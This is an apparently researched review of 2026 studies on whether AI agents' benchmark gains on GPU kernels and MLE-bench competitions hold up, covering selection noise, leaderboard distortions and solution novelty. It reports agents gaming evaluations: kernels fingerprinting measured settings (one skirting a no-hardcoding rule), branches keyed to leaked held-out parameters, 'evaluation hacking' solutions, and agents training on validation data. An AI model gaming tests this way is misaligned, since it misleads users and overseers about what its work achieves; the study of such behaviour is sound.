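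| Tuned branch | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Broken branch | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup proof | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| Leaked setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak hash | 10.4× | 15.7× |
| Overfitted strategy | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sums | 6.87× | 1.02× |

Sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs, has a parameter d, the number of tables to multiply together. In all the measured settings, d is 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with a fast path for d = 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and a slow general loop for everything else. The held-out setting, with d = 3, ran the slow loop. The instructions had forbidden building parameter values into the program as constants. The kernel met this rule because it read d from memory before checking whether it was 2.

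Nine of the 16 failures are of this type, which Gallego calls configuration fingerprinting because the kernel's behaviour depends on which setting it is running. One of the nine has no added branch, so a reviewer who searched the code for suspicious conditions would miss it. In that case, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a small table for each thread. The measured settings use the routine three times per thread, but the held-out one uses it 15 times, so the tables no longer fit in the GPU's registers, its fastest storage. The kernel went from 2.10× to 0.34×.

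**Broken branch.** The lookup proof can use either of two primes for its arithmetic, but the measured settings use only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for both, but a constant of about 9.2 billion in the code for the unmeasured prime was off by 5. The search never ran that code, so it didn't catch the error. In the only other failure of this type, Opus 4.7 wrote versions of a statistical simulation for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and the held-out 24-dimension case ran the version for 32.

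The instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and some models wrote a dedicated branch for it. Gemini's hashing kernel, for example, checks for the exact parameters of the held-out hash function. The four kernels with such branches pass the held-out test and count among the 37 successful transfers, but their results don't show whether they generalise.

The bucket-sum task adds points on a curve into numbered buckets. The measured data spreads the points evenly, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel gave each bucket to one thread. In the held-out data, one bucket receives about 38% of the points, and most of the threads wait for the one handling it. The kernel's strategy is overfitted because it relies on the even spread of the measured data, although it does not recognise any setting.

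Gallego counts the tuned and broken branches as gamed, which gives 11 gamed failures, three overfitted ones and two benign ones. In the benign cases, the held-out setting left no room for improvement. One wave-simulation kernel gained 1.26× on the measured settings, but on the held-out grid both the starting and final kernels ran at 97% of the hardware's limit. "Gamed" is a strong word for some of the 11. For example, Gemini's wrong constant gave it no advantage and looks like an ordinary bug in untested code.

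The 30% could reasonably be somewhat lower or higher. Leaving out the benign cases gives 26%, and then adding the four leaked ones gives 34%. In 12 of the 16 failures, the held-out speedup was between 0.88× and 1.02×, so a user would lose the gain but not much more. Two kernels ran three to four times slower than the starting kernel, and two gave wrong outputs. The 5% threshold also counts some kernels with large losses as successes. For example, the speedup of Opus 4.7's kernel for the bucket sums fell from 8.36× to 1.18×.

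Many gains did carry over. GPT-5.5's kernel for the lookup proof was 46× faster on the measured settings and still 27× faster with the other prime.

Each model had only one search per task, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain. Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's searches. The sumcheck search again produced a kernel that failed on the held-out setting, at 0.89×, but for a different reason. The search that had produced the 0.34× kernel found no improvement this time, and the hashing search again produced a kernel that transferred. The AI model Claude Fable 5 assigned the failure types, and a second AI grader agreed with it on 15 of 21 cases.

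The same caution applies to an experiment in which Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the text that leaked the settings. All four dedicated branches disappeared without that text, which is good evidence that the leak had caused them. GPT-5.5's held-out speedup on one task, a transform used in encryption, also fell from 2.31× to 0.68×, and Gallego attributes this to the missing hint. But the other two models did better on that task without the hint. Opus 4.7 went from a wrong output to 2.29×, and Gemini from 0.54× to 2.17×. With one run per condition, chance could explain a large part of GPT-5.5's drop.

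Gallego also proves that a search can fit a test with very little information. Suppose the possible settings fall into 12 equally common types and a benchmark draws 48 settings at random. By chance, some types turn up more often than others. A search that learns only which of two kernels scored higher can group the types into six pairs and find the more frequent type in each pair with one comparison. It can then build a kernel that is fast on the more frequent types and equally slow on the others. Over all possible settings, this kernel is no better than the original. In simulations, its measured score was still about 14 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, assuming that the kernel can be as fast or as slow on each type as the scale allows. Fitting the test was much easier for the models in the experiment, which had a few fixed settings and exact timings for each.

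### Useful specialisation and worthless correctness

Fitting a kernel to a known shape is normal professional practice. Problem 92 in KernelBench Level 2 runs a chain of operations over 64 channels, and GPT-5.5 wrote the number 64 into the kernel's loop. The compiler can then write out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate results in registers, which helps the kernel reach a 2.2× speedup. Both AI judges in the audit called this a hack because the kernel would give wrong results without warning on a network with 128 channels, but Zhang and colleagues overruled them.

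They are right about a network that is already in use. Its designers fixed the number of channels before training, so that number will not change between requests. The batch size or the length of the text does change, so a kernel fitted to those needs more care. A line of code that rejects any other number of channels would also prevent the silent error. The second case they overruled is less clear. A Level 3 kernel assumes a size of 128, which matches the test, but the PyTorch program's default is 512. Anyone who reused the kernel with the default setting would get wrong results.

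GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut is unsafe even when the shape is known in advance, because it also depends on the signs of the numbers, which change with the data.

Developers can avoid most of the confusion by stating what a kernel assumes. Kundu and colleagues, for example, call their fast 4096 × 4096 matrix multiplication a deliberately favourable case and say it does not show that generated kernels generally beat vendor libraries.

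A kernel can also be correct on every input and still be worthless. KernelBench-Verified leaves out three Level 2 problems because their correct output is always zero. Problem 80 takes the largest number in each row, which leaves one number per row, and then subtracts the row's mean, which is that same number. Problem 83 replaces all positive numbers with zero and then all negative ones. Problem 23 averages the output of GroupNorm, which has just shifted the numbers so that their mean is zero. GPT-5.5's programs for these problems just return zeros, so they would pass with any inputs and be faster on any GPU. The tasks themselves are at fault, since nobody needs a network that always outputs zero.

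Zhang and colleagues say that the output is zero whatever the weights, which is true for Problems 80 and 83 but not for Problem 23. GroupNorm in PyTorch normally has a trainable scale and shift for each channel, which start at 1 and 0. After training, the average in Problem 23 would generally no longer be zero, so the shortcut is correct only for an untrained network.

The zeros in Problems 80 and 83 are the correct output, so no tolerance can catch a kernel that just returns them. Other zeros are wrong and pass only because the tolerance is too loose. One kernel in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* scored 283× this way after writing only 0.3% of its output, and a stricter tolerance would catch it.

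Three other Level 2 problems allow speedups above 10× through algebra. Problem 44, for example, takes an average twice in a row, and the second average is of a single number. Zhang and colleagues kept these problems because their outputs still depend on the inputs. The kernels are correct and the speedups are real, but they come more from removing needless steps in the tasks than from skill at writing kernels.

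### New shapes and number formats

In May 2026, Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues at AMD used their benchmark, *AgentKernelArena*, to test whether agents' kernels still work on input shapes the agents have not seen. The benchmark has 196 tasks in Triton and in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The researchers ran Claude Code, Cursor and Codex with models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, in eight combinations, on AMD's MI300X GPU. The agents could compile, test and time their kernels on several visible shapes. The researchers then tested the kernels for each task on eight hidden shapes, such as a batch of one, a much larger input, or a dimension of prime size like 131 or 4,003.

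Kernels that improved on an existing kernel usually stayed correct on the hidden shapes. Across the eight combinations, 93.6% to 100% of the improved HIP kernels and 90.9% to 99.4% of the improved Triton kernels still worked, counting only cases where the original worked too. When agents wrote HIP kernels from scratch to replace a PyTorch program, 59.7% to 90.3% still worked. Younesian and colleagues attribute the failures to assumptions about particular dimensions.

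The visible shapes may encourage such assumptions. In one of the benchmark's normalisation tasks, Younesian and colleagues show the agent five shapes, from 32 × 128 to 512 × 4,096, and every dimension is a power of two. But part of the difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from which hidden shapes are counted. If an existing kernel fails on an unusual shape, that shape is dropped from the comparison, whereas a PyTorch program rarely fails, so kernels written from scratch have to handle almost every hidden shape.

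Among kernels that still worked on the hidden shapes, the speedups carried over well. The average for Triton kernels changed by less than 10% in every combination, and some of the HIP kernels gained over 20%. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the most reliable kernels written from scratch, averaged 5.20× on the visible shapes and 5.50× on the hidden ones. This suggests that, at least for agents that see several shapes during development, the main risk on a new shape is a wrong result rather than a lost speedup.

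Without timing feedback, models may hardly adapt their kernels to the input size. In an experiment in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models wrote CUDA kernels for ten input sizes. For matrix multiplication, up to 78% of the kernels used one of three values for the tile size, which sets how the kernel divides the matrices into blocks. The share of correct kernels was about the same at every input size. Such kernels are robust, but some are probably slower than they could be for the size requested.

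There is less evidence about number formats. KernelBench-Verified's BF16 results come from new kernels that the models wrote for BF16, so they do not show whether a kernel written for 32-bit numbers keeps its speedup in BF16. In the mutation study by Li and colleagues, many kernels did not run at all with 16-bit numbers, a failure that a user would at least notice.

### New GPUs

Moving a kernel to another GPU can greatly change its speedup. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed the same correct Triton kernels on six NVIDIA GPUs and measured PyTorch again on each one. For the median kernel, the speedup on its best GPU was 2.15 times the speedup on its worst, and in the most extreme case the ratio was 21.4. A typical kernel that runs at 1.5× PyTorch's speed on its best GPU would therefore run at about 0.7× on its worst. On the A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower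 than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20.

These kernels came from older or simpler systems, including single attempts by a Claude model and agents built on DeepSeek-V3.2. Their median speedup over all the GPUs was almost exactly 1×, so even a moderate change could turn a speedup into a slowdown. This would be less likely for kernels with larger speedups. A kernel's speedup also depends on PyTorch's own speed, so it falls if PyTorch is better tuned for the new GPU.

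The performance of kernels written without AI agents also depends on the hardware. *GPU Goldmines* (2026), a paper on tuning kernels that run in web browsers, cites earlier measurements in which performance differed by up to 19.4× between devices. A speedup measured on one GPU is therefore weak evidence of the speedup on another, whoever wrote the kernel.

An agent's skill may also depend on the hardware. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), agents wrote Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms from different manufacturers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 83% to 96% of the operations on each platform, but its speedup was 0.86× on NVIDIA's hardware and 0.18× on a platform the benchmark calls Platform A. These results depend on each platform's compiler and other software as well as on the model.

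A kernel that is fast on only one GPU is less of a problem if an agent can easily write another for a different GPU. *Ave* (2026) describes a system for guiding such agents. The researchers first optimised kernels for AMD's MI300X, then used a GPT model to optimise the same kinds of computation for NVIDIA's H200. The new kernels reached 98% to 100% of the speed of the tuned libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, which are common in large language models.

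## Overfitting and selection on machine-learning leaderboards

Agents that enter machine-learning competitions can also overfit to the data that guides their search. On MLE-bench, this is the validation data that the agent sets aside from its training data. Because the agent chooses an attempt for its high validation score, that score tends to be too high, even if the agent is honest and its code has no bugs.

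### How picking the best inflates a score

Suppose an agent trains 100 models that would each classify 90% of new examples correctly. It tests each model on a fresh random sample of 3,600 examples. Some samples are easier than others, so the measured accuracies vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 such measurements is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the model with the highest score appears to be about 91.25% accurate when its true accuracy is 90%.

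This inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 0.8 points for 10 models to about 1.6 points for 1,000. It is smaller if the agent tests every model on the same sample, because an easy sample raises all the scores, and only the noise that the models do not share can favour one of them. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.75, luck puts the winner only about 0.6 points ahead of the average.

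Testing the winner on new data corrects its inflated score, but noise can also make the agent submit the wrong model. Suppose the models' true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points around 90%. The best of the 100 models is then about 91.25% accurate. The model with the highest validation score appears to be about 91.8% accurate, but its true accuracy averages 90.9%. A held-out test would correct that score, but the agent would still lose about 0.4 points of accuracy by not submitting its best model.

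MLE-bench grades submissions on a hidden test set, so inflated validation scores do not raise an agent's medal rate. Wrong choices lower it.

### Noise in long searches

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) estimated how much agents lose by choosing the wrong final submission. It compared their usual selection with that of an oracle, which picks the submission with the best test score. The oracle raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026). No real agent can select this way. The figure probably also overstates the loss, because test scores are noisy too, and an oracle choosing among 100 equally good models would gain from luck alone.

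Toledo and colleagues also found that test results got worse when agents searched for longer, which they attributed to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, suspected noise instead. In the usual setup, each program the agent writes chooses its own validation split and reports its own score. A mediocre model can score well on an easy split, and a bug can produce a perfect score on any split. The search then keeps building on the program with the inflated score, and better ones cannot displace it.

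Their remedy, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, uses separate software to score the agent's candidates. Before the search begins, the system randomly sets aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to make the final choice. The agent trains on the remaining 80% and never sees the labels for the rest. The software scores every candidate on the same search data and returns only the score. When time runs out, the system submits the candidate that does best on the data reserved for the final choice.

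Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with Gemini 3.0 Pro, eight GPUs and three runs per competition. Their main measure is the mean percentile, roughly the share of human entries that a submission beats.

| | Percentile, 24 hours | Percentile, 72 hours | Medals, 24 hours | Medals, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% | 61.1% |
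| Without it | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5% | 47.5% |

According to these figures, the remedy adds 15.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give 13.0 and 18.4 in their discussion and do not explain the difference. Without the remedy, searching for two more days did not improve the percentile.

If the search had overfitted to the search data, picking the final submission by its score on that data should eventually have produced worse test results. Instead, the results kept improving, and using the untouched 10% for the final choice made almost no difference. The remaining gap to an oracle was about 4 percentile points. This is good evidence that a consistent evaluation prevents the decline, but the experiment introduced the fixed split, the hidden answers and the outside scoring together, so it is less clear which matters most. The disagreement with earlier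 work is also partly about terminology, since many statisticians would call picking a lucky split a form of overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### Medals on the benchmark and on Kaggle

Kaggle still accepts late submissions to some old competitions, so researchers can check MLE-bench medals against the real leaderboards. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, did this for 15 of the benchmark's low-complexity competitions. They ran each system once, with these numbers of medals:

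| System and model | MLE-bench | Kaggle | Competitions with both medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master with DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| RD-Agent with o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AIDE with o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| RD-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |

MLE-STAR won medals in 20% of the 15 competitions on the benchmark, 13% on Kaggle and 7% on both. A difference of one medal means nothing by itself, but all six systems did worse on Kaggle, and their combined total fell from 18 medals to 9. In only three cases did a system win a medal on both the benchmark and Kaggle in the same competition. The other six Kaggle medals came in competitions where the same system had won nothing on the benchmark, so the benchmark is not simply more lenient. Many of these results are probably close to a medal threshold,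 where small changes in the data or the run decide the outcome.

Test sets rebuilt from training data can make a task easier than it was on Kaggle. In a speech-recognition competition, for example, the test set should contain only speakers who do not appear in the training data. The rebuilt version does not keep the speakers apart, so a model can benefit from having trained on the same voices. Chan and colleagues list this among the benchmark's known problems. Rebuilding also puts agents at a disadvantage because it leaves them less training data. The average effect is probably small, given Chan and colleagues' check of sample submissions, but even a small shift can make an agent miss a medal on a crowded leaderboard.

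A model may have read the winning teams' solutions during training, which may help explain why KompeteAI, the system built by Kulibaba and colleagues, did worse on newer competitions. It beat 47.6% of the human participants on the older competitions but 14% on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, where none of the systems they tested won a medal. Exposure to published solutions cannot account for the fall from 18 medals to 9, because the competitions are the same in both columns.

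But recent competitions also differ in other ways. The human participants had nearly the same software and models as the agents, whereas some older leaderboards predate modern deep-learning tools. Kulibaba and colleagues also chose competitions with large prizes and strong participation, where leading teams bring in outside datasets and generate synthetic data. Their agents had only six hours per competition and used models from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what agents of late 2026 would achieve.

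Agents can also find published solutions while they work. KompeteAI searches Kaggle for winning solutions to similar competitions, and its developers had to block information about the competition it was attempting. A held-out test does not detect this help, because a model built from a winning solution does predict the hidden answers well. The score is accurate for that competition but misleading as a forecast of how the agent would do on a problem that nobody has solved yet.

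The MLE-bench leaderboard shows how much an agent's score can vary between runs. For ML-Master 2.0, it gives a mean of 56.4% over three runs with a standard error of 2.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 points for a single run. For MLEvolve, which is steadier, the standard deviation is 2.3 points. A single run's score is unbiased if the developers would have published it whatever the result. But the top score on a leaderboard is likely to be partly due to luck, because choosing the highest score favors lucky results, as it does when choosing the best of 100 models. This effect is larger if the entries are single runs.

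Developers can also let test grades guide their work on an agent. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) describes a campaign on the 22 low-complexity competitions in which developers saw the grades between rounds of development, and the grades influenced later changes. It counts the best medal recorded for each competition and acknowledges that this count does not estimate how often a finished agent would win a medal in one attempt. Some of its three "confirmation" runs are new training runs, but others only replay the same file of predictions.

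An agent can do much better after repeated attempts than on its first. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent called HASTE won medals in 40.9% of 22 competitions in a single pass without prior experience, and in 77.3% of them after several phases in which it stored and reused skills. No test answers entered its search loop, and some of the improvement may be real learning. But someone with a new problem should expect a result closer to 40.9%, unless the stored skills also help on competitions that HASTE has not seen.

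### How medals distort rankings

A medal rate ignores differences between submissions on the same side of a threshold. Ko and colleagues examined this effect on 306 submissions to 17 low-complexity competitions. The submissions came from six versions of an AIDE agent, which used a small Qwen model and had eight hours per run. Before running candidate programs, five of the versions chose or improved them using predictions of what each program would print.

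Of the 31 gold medals, 17 came from a single competition to build a classifier for insulting comments. Only 50 teams had entered it, so gold went to the top five places, and 17 of the agents' 18 submissions won gold. Twelve of the 17 competitions produced no gold medals, and nine produced no medals at all.

The ordinary AIDE agent won gold in 11.8% of its runs, compared with 5.9% for Fusion, a version that merges four candidate programs into one. That is a difference of only three medals, so it is weak evidence for either version. Both won 11 medals of any kind in 51 runs each. Fusion had a higher mean percentile, 47.2 against 36.9. It failed to produce a valid submission in only 2 runs, compared with 11 for AIDE, and its submissions without a gold medal added far more to its average.

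The ranking of much stronger agents also depends on the measure. *AIRA2* tested an agent of the same name, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 competitions. After 24 hours, it reached a mean percentile of 81.5, against 72.7 for CobraAgent. CobraAgent won medals more often (78.9% against 72.2%), but AIRA2 won gold in 41.1% of its runs, against 16.7% for CobraAgent. A buyer might prefer CobraAgent for reliably getting an adequate model and AIRA2 for getting the best possible one, though AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent used one.

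*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) compares its own agent, PRAXIST, with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 on all 75 competitions. PRAXIST won 60 medals, 49 of them gold, and Claude Code won 55, 34 of them gold. But on the 70 competitions where both had a score, Claude Code scored better on 36 and PRAXIST on 33, with one tie. PRAXIST's lead in medals therefore comes from where its scores fell relative to the medal thresholds, and from five competitions in which Claude Code had no accepted score.

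Percentiles can also mislead, because small differences in score can produce large differences in percentile. In a competition to convert written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 96.4% is at the 6th percentile and 99.0% is at the 47th. In another, which asks whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1. A submission scoring 0.99996 wins no medal and drops to the 88th percentile, although no user would notice the difference. Averaging over many competitions reduces the influence of such cases. Each competition's own metric, such as accuracy or average error, is a better measure of practical value, but these metrics differ too much between competitions to average.

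### Why reusing a test set often does little harm

Kaggle competitions provide evidence that searching against a score need not cause much overfitting. Kaggle ranks teams on a public part of the test data during a competition and on a private part at the end. Models overfitted to the public part should score worse on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores for more than one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

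Another 2019 study, by Recht and colleagues, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but those that scored higher on the old sets mostly scored higher on the new ones too.

These findings are consistent with *AIRA2*. Kaggle scores every team on the same hidden data, as Hidden Consistent Evaluation does for every candidate program. The problems in *AIRA2* arose when each program chose its own data split and reported its own score.

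Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation for why reuse does so little harm. They start from a standard result in statistics. If a search can end in only M possible models, and the search's owner fixes those possibilities before looking at the validation data, then with probability 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

|validation score − true score| ≤ √( ln(2M ÷ δ) ÷ 2n )

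where n is the number of validation examples and scores range from 0 to 1. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.9 points for a single model, 2.9 for 100 models and 4.2 for a million. Many possibilities do little harm because M enters only through its logarithm.

This argument can still apply to an agent's search, even though each score can change what the agent tries next and the number of models it might end with is enormous. Suppose a short message, such as one naming the type of network, optimiser and batch size, is enough for somebody else to rebuild an equally good model without seeing the validation data. Then M is at most the number of possible short messages, and the model cannot depend on many accidental features of the validation data.

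Bertran and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, including census records, ImageNet and a language-modelling task. One agent, the explorer, spent up to several hundred rounds searching for better models and saw only each model's validation score. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent compressed its strategy into at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent then built a model from this message and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code or the validation data.

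The rebuilt models matched the explorer's in 38 of 41 cases, and the explorer's own scores held up on separate data. With an empty message, the third agent only reached the level of the explorer's first round, so the messages contained useful information. For the language model, 16 tokens were enough to describe a design with about 30 non-standard choices. At 8 tokens, the message left out the batch size and other details, and the results got much worse.

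In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, which is one bit per attempt. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well as it had with full scores. This version also limits M directly, because 50 attempts with at most seven improvements can produce only a limited number of answer sequences. For the five classification tasks, the resulting margins of error ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and held-out scores were at most 1.9 points.

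The explanation would fail if a short message could also convey an overfitted model. To check this, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting by giving agents the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". On some tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. Some agents then trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Agents working from 128-token messages failed to reproduce the explorer's score at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

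This is strong evidence that agents need not overfit badly when they see only scores, but it does not rule out the smaller effects that decide medals. A rebuilt model counted as a match if it was no more than 5% worse in relative terms, so 85.5% accuracy would match 90%. The inflation of 1.25 points in the example of 100 equal models is well within that margin. The mathematical guarantee for short messages is also loose, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. For a 32-token message, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it limits the error only to about 20 points, so their case rests mainly on the experiments.

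The conditions also differ from those on MLE-bench. Bertran and colleagues' validation sets contained at least 5,000 examples, while some MLE-bench competitions have only two or three megabytes of data in total. As in the stress test, MLE-bench agents can see every answer in their validation split, which they usually make themselves, but nobody tells them to maximise the score at all costs.

Compression does not rule out contamination either. A message as short as "Use the winning team's method" works if the model has read about that method. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorised part of the validation data during training. The steady improvement over many rounds is evidence against this, but they say datasets newer than the model would be a better test.

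### The best results of 2026

*Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most convincing high score on the full benchmark. In its method, HMA, two agents take turns working on shared files. Each agent may run only a few experiments per turn and starts each turn with an empty memory. At the end, one agent reviews the work and chooses the final submission without seeing test scores. In October, HMA won medals in 78.2% of runs with only six hours per competition. This is an average over 225 runs, three for each of the 75 competitions, of which 176 won medals, and not a best-of-three score.

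| System | Published | Medal rate | Hours per competition | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAXIST | August 2026 | 80.0% | 24, or 36 for five competitions | Best accepted attempt per competition |
| HMA | October 2026 | 78.2% | 6 | Average of three runs |
| *Pro² Agent* | November 2026 | 76.0% | 48 | One run |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 73.3% | 24, or 36 for five competitions | One run, five competitions unscored |
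| *Pro² Agent* | November 2026 | 70.7% | 24 | One run |
| *ScienceFlow* | August 2026 | 70.2% | 24 | Average of three runs |

PRAXIST's 80.0% is higher, but for each competition its developers report the highest-scoring official attempt that passed an integrity review. If those scores come from the hidden test set, as the wording suggests, PRAXIST benefited from an oracle, which was worth 9 to 13 points in Toledo and colleagues' experiments. The review was otherwise strict, excluding more than 90,000 attempts and lowering PRAXIST's medal on four competitions. PRAXIST's model fees were also about $3,000, compared with $38,000 for Claude Code, which is a substantial advantage even if the two are equally good.

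*Pro² Agent* describes its 76.0% medal rate as the highest reported on the complete benchmark, but HMA and PRAXIST had already reported higher rates. Its lead over Claude Code is two competitions, and each agent was run only once, with different time limits, so the lead is weak evidence of which agent is better.

Even a reliable ranking may not last when the underlying model changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared three specialised programs for steering agents with DeepSeek's own general-purpose agent software on 16 competitions, switching off any competition-specific starting knowledge for fairness. With an older DeepSeek model, two of the three specialised programs did better than the general software, and the best won medals in 25.0% of runs, compared with 16.7% for the general software. With a newer model, the general software won medals in 77.1% of runs, while the specialised programs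 won them in 37.5% to 68.8%, even though they had two to four times as long.

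## High scores without new methods

On many of these benchmarks, a textbook method is enough for a full score. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent must speed up a document search program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 added an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, so the program no longer has to read every document for every query. With a few small caching changes, this earned the maximum score of 1.0. The solution is good engineering, but it shows little about whether the model could invent a search method.

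### Why known techniques score well

Kernel benchmarks and old Kaggle competitions have metrics set in advance, and an agent can quickly measure its progress. Ouyang and colleagues consider GPU programming well suited to agents because an agent can check correctness and speed automatically and use profiling data to plan its next attempt. Quick feedback favours many small changes. An agent can adjust a tile size, fuse one more operation or average the predictions of several models (ensembling), and keep whatever raises the score.

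The starting point matters even more. KernelBench starts from plain PyTorch, and the tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* start from correct but deliberately poor programs. Suppose such a program takes 100 seconds, the best published techniques cut that to 10, and a new idea would cut it further to 8. The published techniques give a 10× speedup, and the new idea raises it to 12.5×. If the benchmark started from the 10-second program, the published techniques would gain nothing and the new idea would give a 1.25× speedup. An agent with a few hours and a slow starting program will usually do best by applying techniques it already knows, because a new idea may well fail.

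### What counts as new

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses two definitions of novelty from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. A solution is psychologically novel if it differs from everything the agent has already tried in the same run. It is historically novel if it differs from the solutions people have recorded for the task, such as the public notebooks for a Kaggle competition. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a solution is novel only if its core idea lies outside the techniques a competent practitioner would recognise as standard for the task.

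An agent in a competition to predict house prices might try two decision-tree models, then switch to a well-known type of neural network that no entrant used. The switch is new for both the agent and the competition, but the network is still a standard method.

### Three novel solutions out of 252

Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, tested seven models in June and July 2026. Of their 36 tasks, 15 ask for faster software, 10 are puzzles, 7 involve training or improving a model, and 4 ask for faster CUDA programs. The agent has 2 to 12 hours per task, and its final program gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how it compares with the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, for a total of 756 runs.

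| Model | All tasks, average of 3 | All tasks, best of 3 | CUDA, average of 3 | CUDA, best of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.476 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.493 | 0.722 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.490 | 0.529 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.386 | 0.462 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.301 | 0.414 |
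| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.214 | 0.308 |

The best and worst models' scores differ by 0.237 on the average of three attempts but by only 0.122 on the best of three. The weaker models can therefore find good solutions, but less reliably. A user who can test the results may do better with several cheap attempts than with one expensive one. At list prices, three attempts by GPT-5.5 cost about $50 and the best of them scores 0.772 on average, while a single attempt by Opus 4.7 costs about $90 and scores 0.739.

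The seven models scored lowest on the CUDA tasks, averaging 0.43, compared with 0.82 on the puzzles. The agents had trouble finding effective optimisations and implementing them correctly, but they rarely lost an improvement once they had it. Four tasks are too few for a reliable ranking, though. GPT-5.5's best-of-3 score on CUDA was 0.476 in OpenAI's own Codex software and 0.722 in Claude Code.

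To see what kinds of solutions earned these scores, Li and colleagues took the best of the three attempts for each model and task, 252 solutions in total. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes, the version history and the agent's journal, and assigned each solution to one of eight categories.

| Category | What the solution does | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Combines several known optimisations | 111 |
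| Evaluation hacking | Exploits predictable features of the test | 16 |
| Novel approach | Uses an idea outside the standard repertoire | 3 |
| Structural swap | Replaces a naive program with a textbook algorithm | 122 in these five categories together |
| Parameter tuning | Changes only settings, such as the learning rate | |
| Training signal or data | Changes the training data or the reward | |
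| Search and hard-code | Searches for an answer and writes it into the program | |
| Other | Incomplete, crashed or impossible to classify | |

Opus 4.7's solution to the document-search task is typical of those that combined known techniques. It built the same inverted index as GPT-5.5, then added about a dozen known optimisations over more than 20 rounds. Exploits were five times as common as novel approaches, and GPT-5.5 accounted for half of the exploits.

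The three novel solutions came from the models ranked second, fifth and sixth by average score. GLM-5.2 designed a logic circuit that compares numbers without extra storage bits. Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the objects were moving and shifting the pixels accordingly. LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible, and it found that the whole network depends on a handful of bits in the normalisation layers. All three use familiar components in ways that the usual approaches to these tasks do not suggest.

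The true number of novel solutions is probably somewhat higher than three. The researchers instructed Opus 4.8 to choose a conventional category when in doubt, and they manually reviewed only the solutions it marked as novel, so they would not have caught any that it missed. They also did not count a novel solution if another attempt by the same model scored higher. There is no human figure for comparison, and an engineer who had to speed up the document search would also build an inverted index.

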